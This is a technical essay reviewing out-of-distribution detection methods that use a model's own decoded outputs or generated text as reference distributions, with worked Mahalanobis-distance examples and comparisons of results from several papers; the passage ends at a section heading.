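# Using a model's own outputs as the reference for out-of-distribution detection

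## What a reference distribution does and where it can come from

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when a machine-learning model receives an input unlike those it was trained on. A classifier that sorts skin lesions may receive a photograph of healthy skin, and a program that summarises news may receive a cooking recipe. Most models produce an answer anyway, often a confident one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a summariser trained on BBC articles that commonly returned the sentence "All images are copyrighted" when given articles from CNN. A detector that catches such cases lets the system abstain or pass them to a person. Even very large models remain limited by their training data and can be confidently wrong on rare cases, new domains and adversarial inputs, according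 to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

A detector identifies unusual cases by comparing them with a reference distribution, which describes what is usual. In practice, the reference is usually a few statistics estimated from that distribution, such as a mean and a covariance. Developers normally estimate these from real data, which gives a ground-truth reference. If they lack that data, they can estimate them from a model's outputs, which gives a generated reference.

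### From a case to a decision

In-distribution (ID) cases come from the distribution that developers trained the model for, and out-of-distribution (OOD) cases come from one that differs enough to matter for the task. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) formalize this distinction in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. In their setup, the learner trains only on samples from $D_{in}$. Its test cases come from the mixture $(1-\alpha)D_{in} + \alpha D_{out}$, and it must classify each case by which of the two distributions it came from.

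*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) instead defines OOD by density, so a text is OOD if its probability under the ID distribution falls below some small number $\epsilon$. A text can be OOD under one definition and not the other. For example, a genuine BBC article on an obscure subject comes from the ID distribution, but its density may be very low. Detectors mostly use something like density, while benchmarks score them by origin, so some errors of this kind are unavoidable.

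Detection itself usually takes four steps, which the summariser can illustrate.

1. *Represent the case.* The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of numbers. Ren and colleagues average the final-layer vectors over the whole text, so that every document or summary becomes one point, its embedding.
2. *Compare it with a reference.* They fit a Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, to the embeddings of the training texts.
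3. *Compute a score.* A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance (MD), used here in its squared form:

$$\mathrm{MD}(x;\mu,\Sigma) = (x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

4. *Apply a threshold.* The detector flags the case as OOD if the score exceeds a fixed value.

The covariance matters a great deal in the third step. Suppose that embeddings had only two dimensions, that the reference had mean $(5, 3)$, and that both coordinates had variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. For a point that differs from the mean by $a$ in the first coordinate and $b$ in the second, the formula becomes

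$$\mathrm{MD} = \frac{a^2 - 1.6\,ab + b^2}{0.36}$$

The points $(7, 5)$ and $(7, 1)$ are the same ordinary distance from the mean, $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$. For the first, $a = b = 2$, and the MD is $(4 - 6.4 + 4)/0.36 \approx 4.4$. For the second, $a = 2$ and $b = -2$, and the MD is $(4 + 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 40$. The two coordinates tend to rise together in the reference data, so a point where one is high and the other low is far more unusual than you would expect from its ordinary distance.

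If the ID cases followed this two-dimensional Gaussian exactly, a fraction $e^{-t/2}$ of them would score above any threshold $t$. A threshold of 5.99 would accept 95% of them. It would also accept the point $(7, 5)$ but reject $(7, 1)$. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more and are only roughly Gaussian, so developers rarely rely on such a formula to set the threshold. Instead, they score ID cases that weren't used to fit the reference and choose the threshold from those scores.

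### Measuring a detector

The usual measure of performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random OOD case gets a higher OOD score than a random ID case. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID cases that the detector flags. FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positives) is the share of OOD cases that it fails to flag when the threshold accepts 95% of ID cases.

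AUROC depends only on how the scores rank. For example, suppose four ID cases score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four OOD cases score 3.5, 5, 6 and 7. The OOD case scores higher in 15 of the 16 ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

| Scores | Threshold | AUROC | ID cases flagged | OOD cases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 4.5 | 0.94 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| As given | 2.5 | 0.94 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
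| All raised by 3 | 4.5 | 0.94 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The last row matters most for generated references. If a change of reference raises every score by the same amount, the AUROC does not change, but a threshold set before the change can flag most ordinary cases. FPR95 does not change either, because its threshold is reset on the shifted ID scores.

A detector with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at a given threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, which scores images by a classifier's confidence, on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. ODIN's AUROC was 0.90 against SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepted 51% of SVHN images. The same threshold accepted only 4% of images from another OOD set,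 tinyImageNet. Benchmarks often tune the threshold separately for each OOD set, which isn't possible for inputs that haven't arrived yet.

FPR95 values from different papers may not be comparable, because Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some authors treat ID as the positive class and others OOD. For example, *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports a false-alarm rate, the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. Its 2.0% on OffensEval, a collection of offensive language, therefore cannot be compared with FPR95 in the sense used here.

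### Three jobs for a reference

The most obvious use of a reference is to describe the normal class. Whoever assembles this foreground reference decides what counts as normal. Ganguly and colleagues build theirs from about 40,000 safe instructions, taken equally from three public datasets, with no harmful examples. They treat any prompt far from these instructions as a possible threat. The safe texts are all requests to an assistant, so a harmful social media post may stand out partly because it is a different kind of writing.

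A background reference represents data in general, so a detector can judge whether a case lies closer to the normal class than to everything else. Ren and colleagues subtract the MD to the background from the MD to the foreground and call the score the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD). Other methods train directly on contrasting examples. Because real OOD examples are hard to collect, *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to write substitutes for them. The generated data in that paper represent the unusual cases rather than the usual ones.

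The threshold should then be set using data separate from those that shaped the reference. A model tends to fit its training examples slightly too well, so new ID cases look more unusual than they are when compared with the training scores. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore hold back some real images before training and use them to set the threshold. Hofmann and colleagues likewise choose a threshold that accepts 95% of an unseen ID validation set.

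One detector can use data from different sources for these roles. Ren and colleagues fit the foreground distribution for outputs to human-written summaries and the background distribution to summaries that the model wrote. Calling a whole method "data-free" or "generated" is therefore not very informative unless the reader knows which role is meant.

### Four sources

The reference distribution can come from real training data. A sample of documents or images is enough for a detector that looks only at inputs, but a detector that looks at outputs also needs someone to have written a good answer for each input. Developers embed each answer by feeding it to the model as if the model had produced it.

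**Model outputs on real inputs.** Developers still need inputs, but the model generates the answers token by token. These answers are called decoded outputs. The choice of inputs determines how the outputs can be used. Articles from the summariser's own domain would yield a candidate foreground, and a broad crawl of the web yields a background. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 documents from C4, a large English web corpus, for the background.

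A generative model can produce samples without real inputs, starting from only a random draw or a start signal. Nalisnick and colleagues considered using such samples for image models that assign a likelihood to every picture. Their test compares the negative log-likelihood of new images with the value expected under the model. They could estimate that value by averaging over the model's own samples, but they used the training set instead because it gave markedly better detection.

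The clearest recipe for generating reference text from a language model comes from work on compression, which uses a small amount of representative text to shrink a model without damaging it. In *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024) generate this text by giving the model only its beginning-of-sequence token. Across five models and four compression methods, the model's own text preserved accuracy at least as well as the other synthetic datasets in 17 of 20 combinations. Results were mixed in comparison with C4, a dataset of real web text. After one pruning method, Phi-2 averaged 56.4% accuracy with its own text and 54.3% with C4, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 53.8% with its own text and 54.8% with C4.

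This is indirect evidence that such samples resemble the training data, but it does not measure OOD detection. A reference built from a model's own samples needs no dataset, but someone must still decide how to sample. For the three multilingual models, for example, Williams and colleagues restricted the first word to a list of English words.

An image classifier cannot generate images, but synthetic ones can be reconstructed from what it learned. *Detecting Out-of-distribution Examples via Class-conditional Impressions Reappearing* (Chen, Qu and colleagues, 2023) starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step. The adjustments are meant to make the classifier assign the image to a chosen class and to make its internal activations match the averages and variances that its batch-normalisation layers stored during training. Repeating this 2,500 times per class gives a synthetic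 dataset from which to compute reference statistics.

The method needs the full weights and those stored averages, but no natural images. The images it produces need not look natural. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021), which takes a similar approach to synthesising substitutes for training images, reports that its substitutes look very different from the real samples. This may not matter if the detector uses only their internal features.

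A detector can work without training data or synthetic images in its place. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extracts the main directions from the weight matrix of a classifier's last layer and scores an image by how much of its feature vector lies along them. Setting a threshold that accepts 95% of ID cases still requires some ID cases, as it does for all four sources above.

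### Resemblance to the data or to the model

A detector measures how closely a case resembles a reference, which can be ground-truth data or the model's own outputs. Scores from the two references agree only as far as the model reproduces the distribution it learned from. If a summariser writes more uniformly than people do, an ordinary human summary can lie far from the generated reference, and a mistake the summariser often makes can look normal.

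Even with real data as the reference, detection can fail because the detector compares the model's features, not the inputs themselves. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had never required the classifier to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. Li and colleagues conclude that such methods test whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, not whether the input comes from another distribution.

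Their critique also applies to generated references, because a better sample of the normal class cannot restore a distinction that the features lack. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is not always learnable from ID samples alone, even when the ID and OOD distributions never overlap. It becomes learnable under further assumptions, such as a minimum gap between the distributions, and every distance score relies on some assumption of this kind.

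### Why generate a reference at all

The most obvious reason to use a model's own outputs is that documents are plentiful but good summaries of them are not, so a reference for outputs is much easier to build if the model writes the summaries. Ren and colleagues give this as one of their two reasons for using the model to generate the background outputs. The other is that a model's output on unfamiliar material may be visibly worse, which increases the contrast with human answers.

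Sometimes the training data exist but the person building the detector cannot get them. Wang and colleagues cite privacy as a reason, as do Chen and colleagues, who also mention in-house business datasets that are no longer available. Public datasets can also become unavailable. Williams and colleagues mention The Pile, a large text corpus withdrawn over copyright. Of the nine prominent language models they listed in 2024, six had openly available weights but only two had open training data.

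Even with access to a large language model's training data, it can be hard to decide what counts as ID. Hofmann and colleagues list proprietary training data as a limitation, but they also note that so much counts as ID for these models that it is hard to find anything clearly outside it. They add that the ID distribution becomes ambiguous when training has several phases. For example, a developer may train a model first on web text, then on example instructions, then on people's preferences between answers. A rambling forum post is typical of the first phase but unusual in the second, and it is not obvious which phase should define what counts as ID.

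Sampling from the finished model is a practical way around this, since its outputs reflect all the phases together, but it changes the question to what the model now produces. Ganguly and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using curated prompts to define normal as acceptable use, whatever the underlying models were trained on. This works where someone can say what acceptable use looks like and collect enough examples of it.

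## Fitting the contrast class to decoded outputs

Developers who can collect good examples of the normal class usually still lack examples of everything else. Ren and colleagues developed the idea of filling that gap with the model's own answers to web text, for use in summarization and translation.

### The procedure

Their summariser is PEGASUS-Large, a pretrained language model they fine-tuned on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries. Their translator is a smaller model they trained on WMT15, a standard dataset of English sentences with French translations. Both have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The output detector takes four steps.

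1. *Embed the texts.* If the encoder produces vectors $h_1,\dots,h_L$ for the input tokens and the decoder produces $g_1,\dots,g_T$ for the output tokens, the input and output embeddings are their averages:

$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i \qquad\qquad w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} g_i$$

2. *Fit the foreground.* They feed human-written answers through the decoder and fit a Gaussian with mean $\mu^w$ and covariance $\Sigma^w$ to the output embeddings. They use 10,000 examples from XSum for the summariser and 100,000 from WMT15 for the translator.
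3. *Fit the background.* They run the model on the same number of web texts and fit a second Gaussian, with mean $\mu^w_\delta$ and covariance $\Sigma^w_\delta$, to the embeddings of what it writes. The texts are C4 documents for the summariser and sentences from ParaCrawl, a web crawl of English-French sentence pairs, for the translator.
4. *Score a new output.* The model answers the new input, and the detector subtracts one distance from the other:

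$$\mathrm{RMD}_{\text{output}}(w) = \mathrm{MD}(w;\mu^w,\Sigma^w) - \mathrm{MD}(w;\mu^w_\delta,\Sigma^w_\delta)$$

They also compute an input RMD from the encoder's embeddings. Its background comes from the web texts themselves, so it involves no decoded text.

Averaging can hide a few odd tokens in a long text, a weakness that Hofmann and colleagues designed AP-OOD to fix. The output under test is always machine-written, even when the input is an ordinary BBC article, so output RMD compares a machine-written text with a human-written foreground and a machine-written background.

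### Why subtract a second distance

The Mahalanobis distance increases with deviation from the mean in any direction, including directions that have little to do with the domain. Suppose embeddings have two uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, and the foreground mean is $(0,0)$ while the background mean is $(3,0)$. Only the first feature distinguishes foreground from background.

| Output embedding | MD to foreground | MD to background | RMD |
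|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 9 | 18 | −9 |
| (2.5, 0) | 6.25 | 0.25 | 6 |
| (−3, 0) | 9 | 36 | −27 |

The output at $(0,3)$ has a feature value that would be equally unusual in web text. MD ranks this output as more unusual than the one at $(2.5,0)$, which is close to the center of the background distribution. RMD reverses the ranking because the second feature's contribution cancels when the background distance is subtracted.

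The output at $(-3,0)$ resembles neither group but gets the lowest RMD of the three. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which fits its background to part of C4, presents this behaviour as intended. The aim is to find texts that are new to the task in particular, so a text that is rare in general, far from both the task and the web, gets a low score. A developer who wants to catch anything strange would miss such texts by relying on RMD.

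RMD is closely related to a likelihood ratio. If $p_{fg}$ and $p_{bg}$ are the densities of the two Gaussians, then

$$\mathrm{RMD}(w) = 2\log\frac{p_{bg}(w)}{p_{fg}(w)} + \log\frac{|\Sigma_{bg}|}{|\Sigma_{fg}|}$$

The last term is the same for every output, so it affects the threshold but not AUROC. Ren and colleagues suggest reading a negative score as relatively in-domain and a positive one as OOD, but a score of zero means equal density under both Gaussians only if the two determinants are equal. The translator's embeddings have 512 dimensions, so if the background variance were 10% larger than the foreground variance in each dimension, an output with equal density under both Gaussians would score $512 \times \ln 1.1 \approx 49$.

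### What the background added

On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, output RMD had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.424 for the summariser's perplexity, an obvious earlier candidate for an OOD score. Perplexity is high when a model assigns low probability to its own output, so an AUROC below 0.5 means the summariser was on average more confident about these articles than about the BBC articles it was trained for.

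Most of that improvement came simply from using embeddings. The table below shows how much AUROC changed when Ren and colleagues moved from MD to RMD, which isolates the background's contribution.

| Test set | Change for output score | Change for input score |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | +0.014 | +0.177 |
| Newsroom (news) | +0.029 | +0.131 |
| newstest2014 (news, translation) | +0.177 | +0.264 |
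| Koran (translation) | +0.101 | +0.220 |
| MTNT (Reddit comments, translation) | +0.128 | +0.275 |
| Legal text (translation) | −0.127 | −0.122 |

The output background added little for summaries, partly because MD already worked well there. It added much more for translations, except on legal text, where AUROC fell from 0.482 to 0.355. The detector therefore usually ranked legal sentences as more normal than held-out sentences from the training domain.

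The two columns also show that a background can help a great deal without any decoded answers. The input background contains only real web text, and it improved AUROC by more than the decoded output background did on each of the eight translation test sets other than legal text. This doesn't show that real text makes a better background, because input MD usually started lower and had more room to improve.

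### Are the two reasons for decoding sound?

As Ren and colleagues point out, fitting the background distribution to decoded outputs means that no one has to write summaries for C4. The foreground distribution still needs 10,000 human-written summaries or 100,000 translations.

The argument is weaker for the translator. ParaCrawl is a parallel corpus, so each English sentence already has a French counterpart. Fitting a second background to those French sentences would have required no new labels and would have shown directly what decoding contributes. None of the reported experiments fits the output background to these sentences or to any other human answers, so the benefit of decoding itself is untested.

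The other reason given for using decoded outputs was that bad answers provide a sharper contrast. There is good evidence that summaries get worse on unfamiliar material. Human raters judged 100 summaries from each of four datasets. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the median ratings averaged 0.698 for BBC articles, 0.624 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 0.450 for Reddit stories and 0.376 for chat dialogues. The results for translation are less consistent. On BLEURT, an automatic quality measure, Koran passages scored 0.491, below the 0.674 for held-out WMT sentences, but legal text scored higher than both, at 0.781.

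Fitting the background to worse answers can help or hurt detection, because the detector has to separate machine-written ID outputs from machine-written OOD outputs. A toy model shows both cases. Suppose one feature of the embedding captures the subject matter and another captures how machine-written the text looks. The two features are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1 in every group. Human answers to normal inputs average $(0,0)$, the model's answers to normal inputs average $(0,1)$, and human answers to web text would average $(1,0)$.

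| Model's answers to web text and OOD inputs | AUROC, human-written background | AUROC, decoded background |
|---|---|---|
| Average (1, 1): same style as on normal inputs | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Average (1, 2): visibly worse than on normal inputs | 0.76 | 0.83 |

If the model's style is the same everywhere, decoding the background hurts, because the detector then gives weight to a difference between human and machine text that doesn't distinguish the outputs it has to classify. Decoding helps in the second row because the model fails in a way that is specific to unfamiliar inputs. Summarization may well resemble the second row, given phrases like "All images are copyrighted", and translation may be closer to the first. Ren and colleagues note that output scores worked better than input scores for summarization but worse for translation, and suggest that bad summaries look very different from reference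 summaries. But output MD already had this advantage on CNN and Daily Mail articles without a decoded background, so the advantage can't show whether decoding the background helps.

### Legal text and the choice of web data

Legal text is the clearest case of a background making detection worse, but it is debatable whether the detector was wrong. The legal sentences are OOD by origin because they come from a different collection, but the translator handled them best. Of the distinct words in the legal test set, 48.8% also appeared in a sample of the training data, more than for any other test set, including held-out WMT sentences (45.4%). A developer who wants the translator to abstain when it is likely to fail would want the detector to accept legal text.

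Ren and colleagues built such an abstention system by adding the percentile ranks of perplexity and RMD. As they made the translator refuse a larger share of inputs, legal text was among the last it refused. The low RMD of legal text can count as an error in a benchmark and still be useful in practice.

To test whether the choice of web data matters, they replaced ParaCrawl with sentences from C4 documents. They concluded that the method is robust, which is fair for eight of the nine translation test sets, where output RMD changed by at most 0.043, mostly for the better. On legal text, it dropped from 0.355 to 0.259.

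They also state that both backgrounds rank the test sets in the same order, which is only approximately right. With input RMD, IT documents had the second-highest AUROC under ParaCrawl and the fourth-highest under C4, while medical text and newstest2014 swapped places. With output RMD, the Koran overtook IT documents.

The weakness in the $(-3,0)$ example probably affects legal text. A sentence gets a low RMD if it lies far from the background, whatever the reason, and formal legal prose is unlike most of the web. This is a guess, because nobody has measured those distances separately in this experiment. The swap is also a narrow test of robustness. Both datasets are large general crawls, so it provides little information about a background that is small or covers only a few subjects.

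### A classifier in place of two Gaussians

Once there are examples of a normal class and a contrast class, a simpler option is to train a classifier to tell them apart. Ren and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the embeddings and use its logit, the log-odds that a case belongs to the background, as the OOD score. If the two classes are equally common and really are Gaussian, the true log-odds equal half the RMD plus a constant. If they also share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the quadratic terms cancel:

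$$\mathrm{RMD}(w) = 2(\mu_{bg}-\mu_{fg})^T\Sigma^{-1}w + \text{constant}$$

This is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, which is the form logistic regression fits. RMD estimates a separate covariance for each class, so the boundary between the classes can also be curved.

The classifier detected unfamiliar news better than RMD did. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, its AUROC was 0.989 against RMD's 0.958 for outputs, and 0.997 against 0.828 for inputs. The translation results were mixed. On IT documents, for example, output RMD reached 0.951 and the classifier 0.890. The shape of the boundary may not be the only reason the output scores differ, since the paper describes the classifier's output features as decoded embeddings. If that applies to the normal class too, the classifier's normal class was machine-written text, while RMD's was human-written.

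RMD better showed how unusual a case was. It placed unfamiliar news between BBC articles and chat dialogues, whereas the classifier gave all unfamiliar material similar scores. This matters when a developer wants to keep good summaries of unfamiliar articles. Across the four datasets with human ratings, output RMD had a Kendall correlation of 0.385 with quality, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, compared with 0.300 for perplexity and 0.213 for the classifier. Adding the percentile ranks of perplexity and output RMD raised the correlation to 0.415.

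### Later versions for large language models

The procedure assumes that the task's training data can be identified, which is difficult for a general-purpose language model. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) therefore fits both references to the model's own outputs. The foreground is fitted to the tokens of the model's answers to a set of training prompts, keeping only answers above a quality threshold. The background is fitted to all the tokens the model generates for another set of prompts, regardless of quality.

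They score each token separately at each layer of the network and average over the answer:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathrm{MD}(h_l(t_i);\mu_l,\Sigma_l)-\mathrm{MD}(h_l(t_i);\mu^0_l,\Sigma^0_l)\right]$$

Here $h_l(t_i)$ is the vector for token $i$ at layer $l$, and the superscript 0 marks the background. In a supervised version, a linear regression combines the scores from all layers to predict answer quality.

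Because the foreground is machine-written too, a constant difference between human and machine style no longer affects the comparison, which removes the problem in the first row of the toy table. However, someone has to judge which answers are good enough, for instance by comparing them with reference answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues want to identify untruthful answers rather than OOD inputs, and a model can give a false answer to an ordinary question. They report that averaging embeddings over a whole answer had previously done worse than trivial baselines at this task, and that their token-level scores match or beat the best existing methods. Those results support scoring tokens one by one but aren't a test of OOD detection.

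### Asking a model for outliers

So far the model has responded to real web text, and the contrast class has been whatever it wrote. Another option is to ask a language model directly for unusual examples, which is attractive when broad real data are scarce. Hofmann and colleagues give two examples of scarce data, translations from a less widely spoken language and sound recordings of faulty machines, which are hard to collect because faults are rare.

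Abbas and colleagues tested this for classifiers that detect toxic comments and harmful answers, using Llama 3 70B Instruct to write the outliers. For outliers from the same general domain as the normal data, the prompt included normal examples that the outliers should differ from. For a distant domain such as mathematics, the model first wrote a few seed questions, which served as examples for the rest. The researchers removed invalid texts, repetitive texts and texts of unsuitable length, then trained Llama-2 13B to classify inputs as acceptable, unacceptable or out-of-distribution.

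The table gives FPR95 in per cent, so lower is better. The last column shows the best result from four comparison methods that score a classifier trained without outliers.

| Normal data | OOD test data | Trained on real outliers | Trained on LLM-written outliers | Best score without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Maths problems | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 0.1 | 10.2 | 61.9 |
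| Online comments | Statements about minority groups | 4.8 | 12.7 | 83.8 |
| Answers on unethical behaviour | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 22.0 | 55.8 | 89.7 |
| Answers on unethical behaviour | Discrimination and hate speech | 50.6 | 66.4 | 91.7 |

Generated outliers were a full substitute for real ones when the OOD data was maths problems, which are very different from online comments. When the OOD data resembled the normal data, generated outliers were clearly worse than real ones but still much better than none. Adding an outlier class could also make the classifier less accurate on normal data. In the fourth row, accuracy was 83.5% without an outlier class, 73.5% with real outliers and 68.9% with generated ones. Using a smaller generator, Llama 3 8B, raised FPR95 from 10.2% to 13.6% on film reviews and from 12.7% to 18.8% on statements about minority groups.

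These numbers are a best case, because Abbas and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each test set. They asked the generator for film reviews before testing on film reviews, and for implicitly toxic statements about minority groups before testing on ToxiGen, a dataset of subtly toxic and harmless statements about such groups. The experiment therefore measures how well synthetic examples can replace real examples of a *known* kind of outlier, whereas the methods in the last column had no information about the kind of outlier in each test set.

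One additional experiment is closer to deployment. A classifier trained on generated maths problems and generated statements about minority groups had an FPR95 of zero on programming problems, which it had never seen in training. This is encouraging, but code is about as far from online comments as maths is. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether generated outliers protect against an unforeseen kind of near outlier, and the results on near outliers suggest caution.

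### When a generated outlier is normal

A generator can also produce an "outlier" that belongs to the normal class. *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2023) studies this problem in images. Earlier methods trained a generator on ID images and selected the samples that looked least typical, but some of these still showed an ID class, such as a horse. Increasing the share of such images in the contrast class made FPR95 worse, because the classifier learned to give low-confidence predictions for real horses.

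Web text has the same problem, since a broad crawl contains news articles that a summariser should accept. RMD should tolerate this fairly well. If a share $\pi$ of the background outputs average to the foreground mean and the rest average to $m$, then

$$\mu_{bg}-\mu_{fg} = (1-\pi)(m-\mu_{fg})$$

The vector between the two means gets shorter but keeps its direction, so with a fixed, shared covariance the ranking of cases doesn't change. With a large neural classifier the ranking can change, because the classifier can learn from each mislabelled example individually.

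The simplest remedy is to discard generated outliers that lie too close to the normal data. *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (2024) does this using the Mahalanobis distance in the model's feature space. However, this filter cannot distinguish mislabelled normal examples from genuine near outliers with similar features, and those near outliers are the most useful for training.

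Zheng and colleagues avoid having to decide which generated images are truly OOD. An image generator turns a random vector into a picture, so they divide the space of random vectors into two separate regions and call the resulting pictures "auxiliary ID" and "auxiliary OOD". They train the classifier both to separate these two groups and to give auxiliary ID pictures features like those of real ID pictures. If training achieves both goals, the auxiliary OOD pictures must also be separate from the real ID pictures in feature space, even if some auxiliary OOD pictures look like horses to a person.

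That guarantee depends on the classifier separating the auxiliary groups almost perfectly and on the features matching, and neither is certain in practice. Still, average FPR95 was lower than with an earlier method that generated outliers near the edge of the ID data. The reduction was 12.0 percentage points with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, 18.3 with CIFAR-100 and 20.7 with ImageNet.

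## Comparing human-written and generated answers as the normal class

Ren and colleagues used decoded summaries only for the background and needed 10,000 human-written summaries for the foreground. A developer could instead run the summariser on ordinary BBC articles and fit the foreground to its outputs. The foreground would then need no human-written summaries, and the detector would no longer be fitted to human-written summaries but used to score generated ones.

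### The mismatch

The detector scores only generated outputs, so a foreground distribution fitted to human answers models a different kind of text. The vectors are also produced differently, because the decoder receives the human answers as input but generates the tested outputs itself.

This second difference matters less than it seems. Each vector depends only on the article and the words up to that point, so if a person and the model wrote the same sentence, the embeddings would be identical. In practice, people often choose words that the model gives a low probability, and each one changes the context for all later vectors.

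A normal summary of a normal article can therefore lie some way from a human-written reference. Whether this hurts detection depends on how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose all groups of answers have the same covariance $\Sigma$. Let $\delta$ be the shift from the average human answer to the average decoded answer on ID inputs, and let $s$ be the further shift when the input is OOD. The average MD of OOD outputs then exceeds that of ID outputs by

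$$s^T\Sigma^{-1}s + 2\,\delta^T\Sigma^{-1}s \quad\text{(human-written reference)}$$

$$s^T\Sigma^{-1}s \quad\text{(decoded reference)}$$

The extra term is positive if the model's outputs differ more from human writing on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, and negative if they differ less.

The earlier toy model gives a sense of the size. Human answers to normal inputs average $(0,0)$ and the model's answers average $(0,1)$, where the second coordinate again measures how machine-written a text looks. This time the score is plain MD, with no background.

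| Model's outputs on OOD inputs | AUROC, human-written reference | AUROC, decoded reference |
|---|---|---|
| Average (1, 2): more machine-like than usual | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Average (1, 1): style unchanged | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Average (1, 0): closer to human writing | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Outputs could move closer to human writing if, for example, the summariser copied a human-written sentence straight from an unfamiliar article. OOD outputs would then be as far from the human reference as normal outputs, and detection would be no better than chance.

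A decoded reference avoids this problem but can make the summariser's common mistakes look normal.

### The same summariser in two papers

Hofmann and colleagues also tested output MD on PEGASUS-Large fine-tuned on XSum, with four of the same OOD test sets. They present it as the method of Ren and colleagues, but their version seems to differ in an important way. It takes only input texts, encodes each one, generates an output with the decoder and keeps the resulting vectors, so it doesn't use human-written summaries.

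If the experiments follow the algorithm as printed, the two papers' results happen to come close to comparing human-written references with generated ones. The table gives AUROC for both papers, and its last three columns show how each score changed from the earlier paper to the later one.

| OOD test set | Output MD, human-written reference | Output MD, decoded reference | Change in output MD | Change in input MD | Change in perplexity |
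|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 0.944 | 0.627 | −0.317 | +0.039 | −0.008 |
| Newsroom (news) | 0.933 | 0.874 | −0.059 | +0.065 | −0.136 |
| Reddit (stories) | 0.985 | 0.971 | −0.014 | +0.012 | −0.083 |
| SAMSum (chat dialogues) | 0.985 | 0.970 | −0.015 | +0.003 | −0.072 |

The drop on CNN and Daily Mail articles is very large, but the inputs had not become harder to tell apart. Input MD, which doesn't use answers and so can't be affected by the choice of reference answers, was slightly higher in the later paper on all four test sets. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, for example, it rose from 0.651 to 0.690.

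Perplexity depends on the model and its outputs but not on any reference. On CNN and Daily Mail articles it was almost the same in both papers, which suggests that the two summarisers behaved similarly there. On the other three test sets, perplexity fell more than output MD did. A different checkpoint or decoding method could explain the small drops in output MD on those sets, so almost all the evidence for an effect of the reference comes from CNN and Daily Mail.

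Sample size is an unlikely explanation. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 examples for the foreground, and Hofmann and colleagues extracted 100,000. The embeddings have 1,024 dimensions. With Gaussian data, a reference fitted to 10,000 examples would overstate the MD of new cases by about 11% on average, compared with 1% for 100,000. This error affects ID and OOD cases alike, so it matters more for thresholds than for AUROC. The larger sample should also have improved the later paper's results rather than worsened them.

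How a method models the reference outputs may matter more than whether people or the model wrote them. On the same decoded outputs from CNN and Daily Mail articles, a nearest-neighbour method had an AUROC of 0.742, compared with 0.627 for Mahalanobis distance (MD). The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance to the closest training examples, whereas MD assumes that normal outputs form a single cloud around one mean. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) reports that this assumption fails for text generators. Decoded summaries could fit it even less well than human ones, for instance if the model repeats a few stock phrasings, but neither summarization paper tests this.

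Translation provides a second but poor comparison. Averaged over eight test sets, output MD was 0.75 with the human-written reference and 0.71 with the decoded one, while input MD was 0.69 in the earlier paper and 0.71 in the later one. The pattern is the same as in the first comparison but much weaker. The two translators also differ greatly, because Ren and colleagues trained theirs for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000. On IT documents, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.343 in one paper and 0.913 in the other. I would expect MD to differ between such different models whatever the reference, so I give this comparison little weight.

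### Adding a background closes most of the gap

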